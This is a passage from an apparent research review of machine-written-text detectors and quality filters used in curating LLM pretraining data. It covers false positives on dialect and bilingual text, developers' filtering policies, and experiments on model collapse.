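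Earlier detectors did worse on academic prose. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* cites a 2023 study in which literature reviews, which tend to be formal and formulaic, were especially prone to false positives. Geng and Poibeau cite another 2023 study in which a detector flagged up to 8% of real abstracts as machine-written. Better detectors seem to have largely solved this problem, at least for writing by established scientists.

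Neither evaluation reports separate results for non-native writers, and Epoch AI's well-known authors probably include few learners. The low commercial rates are therefore encouraging but inconclusive for non-native writers. If the average rate is 0.1%, a group that wrote a tenth of the passages could have a rate of at most 1%, but a group missing from the sample could have any rate.

Chambers and Kelley ran OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts and compared forums for autistic people with general ones. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. When the researchers cut every post to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. At these rates, a filter would remove four or five more posts per thousand from the autism forums. Posts from those forums had slightly higher perplexity on average, so predictable wording doesn't explain the difference.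 Some of the posts date from after ChatGPT's release, so a few of the flags may be correct.

The figures for this old detector are inconsistent. It flagged under 2% of Reddit posts here, while detectors of the same description flagged 93% of the documents in the Wordvice data and 95% of the passages that Jabarian and Imas collected. Genre is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Some of the researchers may have swapped the detector's two output labels, since it labeled nearly everything human in one study and nearly everything machine-written in the other two. Until someone checks, none of these absolute rates should be given much weight.

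### Open detectors on web pages

Price limits the use of commercial detectors in pretraining. Jabarian and Imas put Pangram's average fee at 2.3 cents per passage. At that rate, checking the 9.7 billion documents the *Olmo 3* team had left after deduplication would cost about $220 million before any discount. The error rates of open detectors are therefore more relevant to filtering a whole crawl.

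Visokay and colleagues set the cut-offs of Open Pangram and Binoculars so that each would flag 1% of human text in a benchmark. On English-only web pages from before 2022, both flagged at least 3%. A developer who tunes a detector on clean benchmark text should therefore expect a much higher false positive rate on the web.

Results for formal prose were mixed, with Binoculars flagging .gov and .edu pages more often than average and Open Pangram flagging them less often.

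| English pages from before 2022 | Open Pangram | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Most central sites | 7.9% | 3.8% |
| Least central sites | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| English only | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| English and another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |

The 7.9% for the most central sites could reflect page templates, which seem to trigger many of Open Pangram's errors, rather than a penalty for quality. The group includes Wikimedia, Harvard and the Financial Times, which publish a lot of carefully edited prose, but also Wix, Yahoo and WordPress.org. A separate count for encyclopaedia articles would show which explanation is right, but there isn't one for them or for legal text. The closest evidence on legal text is the .gov rates and the US Constitution, which Binoculars wrongly flags.

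The rate of 28.5% for bilingual pages is more worrying. A developer who ran Open Pangram on these pages with the cut-off for English, as Visokay and colleagues did, would lose more than a quarter of the human-written ones, whereas Binoculars would remove fewer than 3%. That cut-off may not suit text that is partly in another language. About a quarter of eligible pages in the August 2026 snapshot are labelled bilingual. A menu or footer in a second language can be enough for the label, so it doesn't mean that a bilingual person wrote the page. Still, such pages probably come disproportionately from places where English is not the first language.

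Outside English, the detectors' main weakness is that they miss machine-written text. Open Pangram caught 36% of machine-written texts in a benchmark of eight other languages, half the share it caught in English. Binoculars caught 15%. Visokay and colleagues had to use one cut-off for all non-English languages, because more than half of the non-English pages were in languages that none of their validation sets covered. Their figures imply that Open Pangram wrongly flags very few non-English pages, probably 1% or less. A filter based on it would therefore do little harm to human writing in other languages, but would leave most of the machine-written text in place.

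### How much of the removed text is human

A false positive rate gives the share of human pages that a filter removes. Developers may also want to know what share of the removed pages is human. Let m be the share of pages that are machine-written, s the share of those that the detector catches, and f the false positive rate. Then

human share of removed pages = f × (1 − m) / (f × (1 − m) + s × m)

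If 24 of 100 pages are machine-written, close to the estimate for August 2026, a detector that catches 90% of them removes 21.6 machine-written pages. With a false positive rate of 1%, it also removes 0.76 of the 76 human pages, which is 3.4% of the total removed. With a rate of 5%, it removes 3.8 human pages, or 15% of the total removed.

The result depends heavily on how much machine-written text there is to find:

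| False positive rate | Human share of removed pages, 24% machine-written | Human share of removed pages, 5% machine-written |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 17% |
| 5% | 15% | 51% |
| 20% | 41% | 81% |

If a detector runs on a snapshot from 2019, practically every page it removes was written by a human. A developer can avoid this without losing anything by applying the filter only to snapshots from 2022 onwards. Those later snapshots also contain many old pages, and the developer could protect some of them by keeping any page that appears with the same text in a snapshot from before 2022.

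The measured rates for Open Pangram give a more realistic case. Suppose it catches 72% of machine-written pages, as on the English benchmark, and its error rates from before 2022 still hold. An estimated 32.8% of English-only pages are now machine-written, and about 11% of the English-only pages it removes would be human-written. An estimated 20.2% of bilingual pages are machine-written, and about 61% of the bilingual pages it removes would be human-written.

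A low average false positive rate can also hide a heavy loss for a small group. Suppose one group writes 3% of all human pages and has a false positive rate of 20%, while everyone else has a rate of 0.4%. The average is about 1%, which looks excellent in an evaluation. But the group loses a fifth of its text, and its share of the human pages falls from 3% to 2.4%. The same holds for writers of a dialect if a detector flags them more often. A developer has to measure the rate for each group separately to notice such a loss, but a crawl has no labels for who wrote what.

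Checking flagged pages with a second detector can remove most of the false positives. The commercial model Pangram 4 repeated none of Open Pangram's false positives on old pages, and it missed only 4% of the machine-written texts that Open Pangram had caught on the English benchmark. A developer could therefore run Open Pangram on every page and pay to run Pangram 4 only on the flagged ones. This would spare nearly all the human-written pages that Open Pangram wrongly flags and still remove almost all the machine-written pages it catches, but it would not catch the ones Open Pangram misses. It would also still be expensive if Open Pangram flags a tenth or a fifth of the crawl.

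### Human writing that an AI has edited

These calculations assume that every page was written either by a human or by a machine, but many pages are a mixture. A researcher in Seoul may write a paper in English and have an LLM correct it, or write it in Korean and have an LLM translate it. Geng and Poibeau argue that in some of these cases the LLM is only a language aid and the intellectual work remains the author's, but Visokay and colleagues count text as AI-generated if a language model has revised it.

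A developer who wants to stop new models from learning the stock wording of old ones should treat a page heavily polished by a model as machine-written, even if a person had the ideas. But removing a researcher's polished paper is a mistake if the purpose is to keep out invented facts and unchecked pages.

Detectors also differ in how much of a text must be machine-written before they flag it. Visokay and colleagues tested them on 258 English essays and scientific texts that recruited authors had written with a language model. The model had produced 77% of the words in the median text. Open Pangram flagged 94% of the texts, and Binoculars flagged 34%. Binoculars flagged fewer than half of the texts in which the model had written more than three-quarters of the words. The supervised Pangram detectors flagged at least a quarter of the texts in which the model had written less than a quarter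 of the words.

In the 2023 experiment with TOEFL essays, the seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays that learners wrote alone. If edited text counts as machine-written, they also missed 88% of the essays that ChatGPT had polished. A learner could therefore avoid a false accusation by using AI. A detector like Open Pangram reverses that incentive because it flags text that AI has polished.

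Non-native writers plausibly use AI for editing more than native writers do, since they have more to gain from it, but the evidence is indirect. In the Wordvice data, professional editing lowered the share of texts that MAGE flagged by 13.0 percentage points before 2023 but by only 3.1 points afterwards. One explanation is that many authors had already run their drafts through an LLM before sending them to an editor. The web estimates show less machine-written text on bilingual pages than on English-only ones. This suggests less AI use by non-native writers, but the language of a page is a poor guide to its author's first language.

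If non-native writers do use AI more, even a perfect detector would remove a larger share of their writing. Suppose that LLMs have edited 40% of the pages by non-native writers and 20% of those by native writers, and that a filter removes exactly these pages. The filter has no false positives if LLM-edited pages count as machine-written, but non-native writers still lose twice as large a share of their pages. Their remaining pages are the unpolished ones, which a quality filter based on Wikipedia is more likely to reject.

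It can be impossible to determine whether a particular text was machine-written. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing placed its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the organisers had not reached a conclusion when Visokay and colleagues described the case. A pretraining data pipeline makes the same judgement billions of times, and the writers never learn of it.

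Developers can choose how much AI editing to tolerate. EditLens estimates how far an AI has changed a text, so a developer could keep lightly corrected pages and remove only those that an LLM largely rewrote. Jabarian and Imas similarly suggest that teachers could set a very low limit on false positives, so that work with corrected grammar is unlikely to be flagged. Both approaches let through more text that is fully machine-written.

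## What happens to dialects when both filters run?

Quality filters and word blocklists tend to remove dialect text at a higher rate than mainstream English. No published study seems to have run both a quality filter and a machine-text filter on the same dialect pages, so the effect of a machine-text filter on the remaining dialect text is mostly unknown. The evidence on quality filters is also weaker than it looks, because the classifier that researchers use to find dialect in a corpus is often wrong.

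Most of this research concerns African American Language (AAL), also called African American English, a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans use. In AAL, "he be driving" means that he drives habitually, and a speaker can leave out "is", as in "he at home". Studies usually compare AAL with White Mainstream English (WME), the variety associated with White Americans and common in edited prose.

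### A blocklist of words

C4 is an English corpus made from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. Its developers dropped every page containing any word from a list of offensive terms, originally written to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version that skips this step. The blocklist removed about 30 million of 395 million documents (8%) but 21% of the tokens, presumably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

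To identify dialects, the team used a model that other researchers had trained on 60 million tweets with known locations, combined with US census data on race and ethnicity. The model gives each document a probability for each of four varieties, and the team labelled the document with the most likely one.

| Variety | Share that the blocklist removed | Share of the finished corpus |
|---|---|---|
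| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | About 2% |

One reason for the gap is that a word can be a slur from one speaker and friendly from another, and a blocklist treats both uses alike. The blocklist is also imprecise at its intended job. When Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents by topic, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups, and other groups covered medicine, law and politics.

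These figures show that a rule that makes no reference to dialect can remove several times as much of one variety as of another. They are weak evidence about perplexity filters, because the blocklist doesn't measure predictability or polish.

### GPT-3's filter and school newspapers

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, tested a quality classifier on writers from different places. They rebuilt GPT-3's filter from its published description and used it to score 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 in the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools. All the writers are students producing the same kind of text, and each school's location links its newspaper to census data.

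The filter's score is the probability, from 0 to 100%, that it assigns to a text being of high quality. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, more educated and more urban places got higher scores. A regression on 968 of the schools separated these factors.

| Difference between schools, other factors equal | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| County entirely rural instead of entirely urban | −6.9 points |
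| Share of adults with a degree 50 points higher | +3.0 points |
| Median home value doubled | +1.0 point |
| Number of students doubled | +0.6 points |
| Public instead of private school | +1.5 points |

Each effect is modest, and together the factors explain 14% of the variation between schools. But the effects add up, and the model predicts a gap of about 13 points between a school in a city where 70% of adults have degrees and homes cost $800,000 and an otherwise similar school in a rural county where 20% have degrees and homes cost $100,000.

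Topic affects the score far more than place does. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length raised the score by 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. These results don't measure dialect directly, but people often write dialect in personal posts and comments, which tend to be short and full of first-person pronouns. A filter that scores text this way would probably give such writing lower scores even if it ignored the dialect itself.

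Gururangan and colleagues found that the filter's scores agreed little with three other standards of quality, which weakens the argument that it favours some places because their writing is better. Articles from factually reliable and unreliable news sites got similar scores. Pulitzer-winning poetry and plays scored below Pulitzer-winning non-fiction and fiction, and even below amateur fan fiction. Across 12,100 TOEFL essays by non-native writers, the correlation between the filter's score and the examiners' mark was only 0.12. The score was much more strongly related to the essay question than to the mark. Essays on whether advertisements oversell products scored about 70 points higher than essays on whether to travel in a group.

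### Twelve corpora and sixteen filters

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) extended the work on C4 to 12 open corpora, using the same dialect classifier. The table shows some of the results.

| Corpus | Main filtering | Documents labelled AAL |
|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 | Very little | 0.18% |
| C4 without the blocklist | Rules | 0.11% |
| C4 | Rules and blocklist | 0.07% |
| FineWeb | Rules | 0.03% |
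| DCLM | Rules and a quality classifier | 0.01% |
| FineWeb-Edu | Rules and an educational-value classifier | 0.0009% |

AAL-labelled documents are 200 times as common in RedPajama-v2 as in FineWeb-Edu. The RedPajama-v2 share is a rough estimate from a sample, with a margin of error of 0.09 percentage points, and the raw counts in the same results would give 0.39%. The two corpora also differ in many ways besides the final filter.

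Comparing FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu is fairer because FineWeb-Edu is a subset of FineWeb. The share of AAL-labelled documents falls by a factor of about 30 between them, so an AAL-labelled document was roughly one-thirtieth as likely as the average document to pass the educational filter. Dialect doesn't account for all of this drop, because a filter for teaching material will also reject song lyrics and chat written in mainstream English.

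Deas and colleagues then ran 16 filters on individual texts. The filters included language identifiers, a toxicity classifier, a perplexity filter, and the classifiers behind DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, but no machine-text detector. The texts were RedPajama-v2 documents to which the dialect classifier gave at least a 0.8 probability of being AAL, and an equal number with at least a 0.8 probability of being White-aligned English. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the AAL texts lower scores on average, which makes those texts more likely to be removed. These averages don't show how many documents a filter would remove at a realistic cut-off. The AAL texts were also about a third shorter on average, and some filters give longer texts higher scores.

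Two of the three exceptions were classifiers that use Wikipedia as their example of good writing. This is surprising, because a filter that favours text resembling an encyclopaedia should penalise dialect more than most filters do.

### What the dialect classifier finds

The most likely explanation is that many of the "AAL" documents contain no AAL. Three native speakers with training in linguistics or language technology read 1,054 C4 documents that the classifier had labelled AAL. They found features of AAL in 44.7% of the texts to which the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23.0% of those to which it gave 0.9 or more. Many of the others were lists of search terms and artists' names. The classifier was trained on tweets, where a name like Lil Wayne is a good clue to the variety, so a page that just lists rappers gets a very high probability.

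The filter experiment used only documents with a probability of at least 0.8. If RedPajama-v2 resembles C4, about 70% of the experiment's AAL group had no identifiable AAL, and the share could be higher because RedPajama-v2 has had less cleaning. Some of the 13 filters may simply have marked down keyword lists, as they should. Such lists might also explain the results from the two Wikipedia classifiers, because an encyclopaedia contains many musicians' names. The same doubt applies to the 42% that Dodge and colleagues report, because pages of rap lyrics and lists of explicit song titles are especially likely to contain a word on the blocklist.

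In a second test, which avoids the classifier for some of its texts, Deas and colleagues ran the filters on transcribed conversations between AAL speakers, on hip hop lyrics and on tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations highest, and 12 scored tweets higher than lyrics. Most filters therefore scored everyday AAL speech higher than the AAL that is common online, but the web has few transcripts of conversation. The test had no matching conversations or lyrics in WME, so it cannot show how much dialect alone lowers a score.

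Grammar provides better evidence that filtering affects real dialect. Deas and colleagues used a separate model to look for 17 grammatical features of AAL in C4 with and without the blocklist. All 17 were rarer after filtering, but some declined more than others. Leaving out the verb, as in "he at home", was the most common feature before filtering and far less common after it. Filtering therefore leaves models trained on C4 with less AAL, and with a different mix of its features from the one on the web.

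Even texts with genuine AAL features are often not written by AAL speakers. In filtered C4, the annotators thought 51% of these texts were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. They judged about 70% of this group, or roughly 36% of all the texts with AAL features, not to be human-written. The rest of the group included text from company accounts using AAL-like phrases to sell things and forum posts that exaggerated the dialect.

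A machine-text filter might therefore remove imitation dialect as well as real dialect, and removing the imitation could improve the data. But C4 dates from 2019, before chatbots, and the annotators were told to count advertisements as non-human. Much of this text is probably promotional copy and keyword spam, which a detector trained on the output of recent LLMs may not recognise.

### Detectors on dialect

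A language model that has seen little AAL should predict it badly. In principle, a perplexity-based quality filter may therefore remove AAL text, while a likelihood detector is unlikely to flag it as machine-written, as with the invented forum post in the earlier examples.

The protection should be weaker with Binoculars, because dialect may raise its baseline as well as the perplexity. A supervised detector offers no such protection in principle. If its human training examples contain no dialect, we can't predict how it will classify a page of dialect.

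*BAID* tests this directly with human-written AAL tweets, text messages in Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore), and short texts in standard American English. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrote each text in the same variety. Desklib and E5-small are supervised detectors, and ZipPy measures how well a text compresses alongside AI-written samples, an indirect measure of predictability.

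| Share flagged as machine-written | Desklib | E5-small | ZipPy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, AAL | 80% | 29% | 2% |
| Human, Singlish | 74% | 65% | 2% |
| Human, standard American | 65% | 3% | 1% |
| AI, imitating AAL | 66% | 2% | Under 1% |
| AI, imitating Singlish | 67% | 9% | Under 1% |
| AI, standard American | 88% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

(The table omits a fourth detector, RADAR, whose results for human and AI texts contradict each other.)

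Both supervised detectors flagged the two dialects more often than standard English. They also flagged human dialect more often than the AI's imitation of it, so they did worse than guessing on these texts. ZipPy flagged almost none of the dialect, which fits the argument about predictability, but it flagged almost nothing else either.

These rates probably don't apply to a web crawl. Tweets and text messages are much shorter than the pages a pipeline usually scores, and Desklib flagged most of the short human texts whatever their variety. The three sets also come from different collections, so they may differ in topic and length as well as dialect. School essays are longer and edited, and Desklib flagged similar shares of those by Black pupils (13%) and White pupils (14%). But *BAID* does not record how much AAL the pupils used, so it remains unclear whether dialect would make a difference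 in longer texts. Desklib also flagged 23% of essays by pupils still learning English and 15% of the others.

Li and Wan (2025), in *Who Writes What*, come closest to testing detectors across world Englishes. They ran detectors on essays by 2,569 students in an Asian collection and on imitations by 12 LLMs. The collection divides students into native speakers, those who use English as a second language (as in countries like Singapore), and those who learn it as a foreign language. After adjustment for other traits, the detector Binoculars correctly classified 94.8% of texts in the foreign-language group, 93.4% in the second-language group and 89.8% in the native group.

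This result may not be good news for second-language writers, because the differences could come entirely from how well Binoculars catches the AI essays rather than how often it wrongly flags human ones. There are 12 AI essays for every human one, so a detector that called everything machine-written would be right 92% of the time. There were also only 73 native speakers.

Most other varieties have been studied even less. *False Positives in AI Writing Detection* (2026) is a small study of essays by Filipino students. There seems to be no published test on Indian or Nigerian English, although India and Nigeria each have tens of millions of English speakers. Visokay and colleagues let their detectors' error rates vary with a page's language, length, domain and position in the web's link network, but they treat all English-only pages as one variety.

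The tools for studying quality filters have the same gap. The dialect classifier offers only four varieties, all based on US census groups, so it has to assign an Indian newspaper or a Nigerian blog to one of them. Deas and colleagues found a lyric among the AAL documents, with the line "Catch am, catch am!", that appears to be Nigerian Pidgin. The annotators also came across Hawaiian Creole.

These varieties may be scarce before any quality classifier runs. Dodge and colleagues looked up where the pages in C4 were hosted. For every 10,000 pages hosted in the United States, there were 340 in India, 10 in the Philippines, 6 in Pakistan and 3 in Nigeria. Many sites use servers abroad, so these figures understate how much people in those countries wrote.

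*AboutMe* (2024) studies filters using website authors' descriptions of themselves. Running a machine-text detector on pages with these descriptions could show which groups lose text to both filters, without a dialect classifier.

### The two filters in sequence

Without measurements of both filters, one can still work out how much the second could change. Let q be the share of a group's human-written pages that pass the quality filter, and f the detector's false positive rate on the pages that pass. Then

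share that survives both = q × (1 − f)

The example below uses C4's blocklist rates for the first filter, so q is 58% for AAL and 93.8% for WME. For the second filter, it uses three pairs of false positive rates. The 4.5% rate is Open Pangram's on older English pages, and the last row uses E5-small's rates on short texts.

| Machine-text filter | AAL that survives | WME that survives | AAL rate relative to WME |
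|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 94% | 0.62 |
| Flags 4.5% of WME, no AAL | 58% | 90% | 0.65 |
| Flags 4.5% of both | 55% | 90% | 0.62 |
| Flags 3% of WME, 29% of AAL | 41% | 91% | 0.45 |

A detector that removes no dialect does almost nothing to offset the first filter, because it can help only by removing mainstream pages, and a usable detector removes few of those. It would have to discard 38% of human-written WME to close the gap. A detector biased against dialect can widen the gap much more than this one can narrow it. So even if unpredictable dialect is safe from a likelihood detector, dialect writers benefit little.

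The false positive rate in this calculation must be measured on dialect pages that have already passed the quality filter. These are likely to be the ones closest to mainstream prose, such as an interview that quotes a few lines of AAL. A detector may classify them quite differently from tweets, most of which the quality filter would remove first.

Machine-text filtering could also raise the share of dialect in the corpus by removing other text. Suppose a corpus of 100,000 pages contains 70 AAL pages and 24,000 machine-written ones, all in mainstream English. A detector that catches 72% of the machine-written pages and flags no human-written ones removes 17,280 pages. The share of AAL then rises from 0.07% to 0.085%, although the number of AAL pages is still 70.

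This gain depends on the machine-written text being in mainstream English. If the web also contains AI imitations of AAL, the result depends on whether the detector can tell them from real AAL. At Desklib's rates from *BAID*, a filter applied to 100 real AAL pages and 50 imitations would leave 20 real pages and 17 imitations, so the imitations would grow from a third of the apparent AAL to nearly half.

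## What do published pipelines do about machine-written text, and does removing it help?

Published policies on machine-written text range from removing it to adding more. Microsoft removes whole websites that contain a lot of AI-written pages, Hugging Face left such pages in FineWeb, and Nvidia added 1.9 trillion tokens of synthetic text to its corpus Nemotron-CC. There is very little direct evidence on whether removal helps. One comparison found that a model did better without the text detected as machine-written, but its published summary omits most of the details needed to judge the result. FineWeb's tests found no obvious harm from leaving the text in.

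### Removing whole websites

The clearest removal policy is in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a June 2026 technical report on a reasoning model. The team pretrained the model on 30 trillion tokens of public and licensed human-written text. It used no synthetic training data or open training corpora, and it tried to remove AI-written pages from the material it collected, because it considers abilities copied from other models less robust and harder to steer than abilities learned from scratch. Training on chatbot-written pages means learning from another model's output, so a developer who wants to avoid imitating other models has a reason to remove them even if they don't lower benchmark scores.

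Microsoft scores pages with its own detector, and staff inspect websites by hand to find the ones with extensive AI-written content. The pipeline then drops those sites entirely, including any human-written pages on them. Scattered AI-written pages on other sites stay in unless a later step removes them.

It is unclear where AI-content filtering comes in the pipeline. The report's appendix describes it after the blocklists, which cut the crawl from 1.2 trillion pages to 794 billion, and before deduplication. A quality model later drops the lowest-scoring 70% of English pages. But a diagram of the same pipeline puts AI-content filtering in the final stage, so the team may filter twice.

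The order in which a developer runs the quality filter and the machine-text detector can change the result when the quality filter keeps a fixed share of pages. Suppose 24 of 100 pages are machine-written, the quality filter keeps the top 30%, machine-written pages are twice as likely as human ones to pass it, and the detector makes no mistakes. If the quality filter runs first, it keeps about 12 machine-written pages and 18 human ones, and the detector then removes the 12. If the detector runs first, the quality filter keeps about 23 of the 76 human pages. That is five more human pages, because machine-written pages no longer take up places in the top 30%. If the quality filter used a fixed score as its cut-off instead, both orders would keep the same 18 pages.

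Microsoft AI's account of the pipeline gives no detection threshold, false positive rate or count of the sites removed. It also doesn't include an ablation of this step, which would compare models trained identically except for this filter. The team describes a general procedure for testing each of its datasets in this way, so it may have unpublished results for the filter.

Other developers' models still influenced which human text stayed in the corpus. The team used a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family to turn each page into the vector that its quality model scores, and a larger Qwen model to assess web pages about code. Where the team used language models to extract text, the models could only keep or remove passages, so the corpus contains no text that they wrote.

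Microsoft also had enough web text to discard some human writing. The blog post summarising the report, also called *MAI-Thinking-1*, gives the final mixture. After filtering, the team had 8.1 trillion tokens of general web text but trained on only 4.5 trillion, which was 14.9% of the mixture. Code made up more than half. A developer with this much spare web text loses little volume by removing a doubtful site, though the people who wrote for it still have their work excluded.

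### Leaving it in, adding more or avoiding it

Hugging Face's *FineWeb* corpus covers 96 crawls up to early 2024. None of its filters targets machine-written text, and the team knew of no foolproof way to detect it. The main filtering steps for *Olmo 3* and CuraWeb do not include a machine-text detector either. The amount of machine-written text in these corpora therefore depends on the age of the crawls and on which text the quality filters keep.

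Nvidia's Nemotron-CC adds synthetic text to a web corpus. Small language models produce this text by rephrasing existing web pages, according to Datology AI, a company that curates training data. *SYNTH* (2025) replaces the web crawl entirely with generated text based on Wikipedia articles.

Developers can also avoid most machine-written text through their choice of sources. DCLM starts from crawls made before 2023, when there was little machine-written text. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) describes a large corpus that, for legal reasons, avoids the copyrighted and proprietary text in most others. Any older text in such a corpus, such as a book from 1900, doesn't have to be checked for machine writing, but recent openly licensed documents can still be machine-written.

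| Corpus or model | Main source | Text written by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Web, code, books and papers, up to 2025 or 2026 | Removes websites with a lot of it, adds none |
| FineWeb | Common Crawl up to early 2024 | Leaves it in |
| Nemotron-CC | Common Crawl | Adds 1.9 trillion tokens |
| DCLM | Common Crawl before 2023 | Little in the source |
| SYNTH | Wikipedia articles | The whole corpus |

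### FineWeb's comparison of crawls

While testing its filters, the FineWeb team noticed that some crawls produced much better models than others. For each of the 96 crawls, it trained two 1.8-billion-parameter models, each on a different random sample of 27 billion tokens, and averaged the benchmark scores of the last three saved versions of both models. The 192 models took more than 60,000 H100 GPU hours.

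Hugging Face wondered whether text from ChatGPT was part of the reason the last few crawls did well. It counted seven words and phrases that ChatGPT uses often, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "it's important to note". Their frequency was roughly constant until a crawl in spring 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and then rose steeply. Hugging Face concluded that synthetic text did not seem to harm the newest crawls drastically and might even have improved them, but that this might not hold for much larger training runs.

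The comparison can't show that machine-written text caused the good scores of the last few crawls, because crawls differ in many other ways. Each covers a different set of websites, and a later crawl has had more time to pick up copies of benchmark questions. Scores also varied a lot between crawls from before ChatGPT. The team looked at changes in the most common web addresses and at leaked test questions, but found no conclusive explanation for this variation.

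It can't rule out harm either. Growth rates estimated by Visokay and colleagues imply that about 7% of pages in all languages were machine-written by April 2024. Suppose a model trained only on machine-written pages would score 5 points lower than one trained only on human-written pages, and that scores fall in proportion to the share of machine-written pages. At 7%, the loss would be 0.35 points, which would be easy to miss among crawls that differ for unknown reasons. The phrases are also a rough measure, since people write "delve" too and many AI-written pages contain none of the seven.

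According to a later Hugging Face post, the result showed no degradation from naturally occurring AI-generated text. This claim is stronger than the original conclusion, which ruled out only drastic harm in fairly small training runs.

Small training runs may not settle whether removing machine-written text helps, because a data mixture that does better at a small scale can do worse at a large one. Microsoft AI's blog post *MAI-Thinking-1* reports that a mixture with extra science and mathematics beat another on those subjects at 5 billion parameters but fell behind partway through a much larger run. The team traced this to two sources of good but repetitive text, which made up 11.8% of the losing mixture and 0.3% of the winning one. Small models benefited from seeing similar material again, while large ones had already learned it. Machine-written websites may pose a similar problem, since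 Dolezal and colleagues found them more alike in content than other sites. If so, tests on small models would understate the harm of training on them.

### Training with and without the detected text

A better experiment would train otherwise identical models on a single crawl with and without the pages that a detector flags. Barbaro, Dyka and Palumbo did something close to this with FineWeb and a detector from UncovAI. They compared the dataset with the detected text, the dataset without it, and a version with some of the human text removed instead.

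The third version matters because removing text also makes a dataset smaller. Suppose that a dataset has 100 billion tokens and the detector flags 10 billion:

| Version | Human text | Detected text | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 90 billion | 10 billion | 100 billion |
| Detected text removed | 90 billion | 0 | 90 billion |
| Human text removed | 80 billion | 10 billion | 90 billion |

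The last two rows have the same total, so a difference between them can't be due to size. These numbers are invented, and the design assumes the researchers matched the totals. Barbaro and colleagues report that the synthetic text seemed to make the model less capable, and that the model trained on less data, all of it human-written, performed better.

This is the most direct evidence in favour of a machine-text filter. But the abstract gives no model size, number of training tokens, benchmark or effect size, so it supports little more than the claim that filtering helps. It also doesn't mention repeated runs, which would show whether the difference is larger than ordinary variation between models.

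Even a large and careful version of this experiment would not show whether removing machine-written text itself helps, because the pages a detector flags differ from the rest in more than authorship. For example, Open Pangram's false positives cluster on sites with particular page templates, and AI-written text is more common on commercial sites. Removing flagged pages might improve a corpus because it removes templates and sales copy.

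One way to check would be to repeat the experiment on a 2019 crawl. Nearly everything the detector flags there is human-written, so any improvement must come from other features of those pages. If removal raised the score by 1 point on the 2019 crawl and by 3 points on a recent one, machine authorship could account for at most about 2 points. The detector would also flag more of the recent crawl, so the researcher would need to remove the same share of pages from both. No published study seems to have done this.

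### Model collapse

The best-known argument for removing machine-written text is model collapse, the loss of quality and variety when models train on the output of earlier models. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, 2025) summarises two causes from earlier work. First, sampling can miss rare text. A phrase that a model would use once in 1,000 sentences is missing from a sample of 1,000 sentences about 37% of the time, and a model trained on that sample may never learn it. Second, no model fits its training data perfectly, so each one gives some probability to text that people would not write. Both errors build up when each model learns from the last.

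Human data changes the result because it puts the lost material back. Suppose each model uses some rare turn of phrase 20% less often than its training text does. If every model trains only on the previous one's output, the phrase falls to 0.8 of its original frequency, then 0.64, and after nine rounds to 0.13. Now let a share h of the training text be fresh human writing in every round, and let d be the loss per round. The frequency then settles at

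long-run frequency, relative to human text = h / (1 − (1 − h) × (1 − d))

With d = 0.2 and half the text human, this is 0.5 / 0.6, or 83%. The next table adds a filter that removes 72% of the machine-written text and no human text.

| Human share before filtering | Long-run frequency, no filter | Long-run frequency, with filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 36% | 66% |
| 50% | 83% | 95% |
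| 76% | 94% | 98% |

In this simple model, if 76% of pages are human-written, which is about today's share, rare phrases lose 6% of their frequency and then stop declining. A filter matters much more if human text becomes scarce. The model leaves out a lot, including that people choose which AI text to publish. The 20% loss is also an invented figure.

Drayson and colleagues ran the process on two small language models, GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and SmolLM2 (360 million). They fine-tuned each model, meaning they trained it further, on Wikipedia text, then gave it the first 256 tokens of each passage and had it write the next 256. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on these continuations and repeated the cycle. The table shows perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text (lower is better) for the version of each model trained on human text and the version from nine rounds later.

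| How the model chooses each token | GPT-2 | SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most likely token | 29.3 → 82.7 | 13.4 → 90.2 |
| From the 50 most likely | 29.3 → 48.4 | 13.4 → 19.0 |
| At a slightly low temperature (0.9) | 29.2 → 44.6 | 13.4 → 23.7 |
| From the full distribution | 29.3 → 58.6 | 13.4 → 14.8 |

The damage depends heavily on how text is sampled from the model. SmolLM2 got only slightly worse after nine rounds of training without new human text, as long as its output was sampled from the full distribution, but GPT-2 did badly under the same conditions.

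The researchers then mixed human text back in and hid the labels. They trained a detector on text from 27 language models and used its scores to decide how often each passage appeared in the training data. After nine rounds, in all 12 combinations tested, the models trained this way had lower perplexity than models trained on the whole mixture. The reduction was between 1.5% and 7.4% in 11 combinations and 25.7% in the other, where GPT-2 sampled from the full distribution and half the text was human.

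With equal amounts of human and machine text, the method beat training on the human text alone. Drayson and colleagues take this as evidence that well-chosen synthetic text is useful, but the weighted models may have done better because they trained for longer. The method draws 1.5 times as many passages as the mixture contains, with repeats. If half the mixture is human, that is three times the number of human passages. Longer training could also explain part of the gain over the unfiltered mixture. A run on human text with the same number of training steps would separate the effect of longer training from that of the synthetic text.

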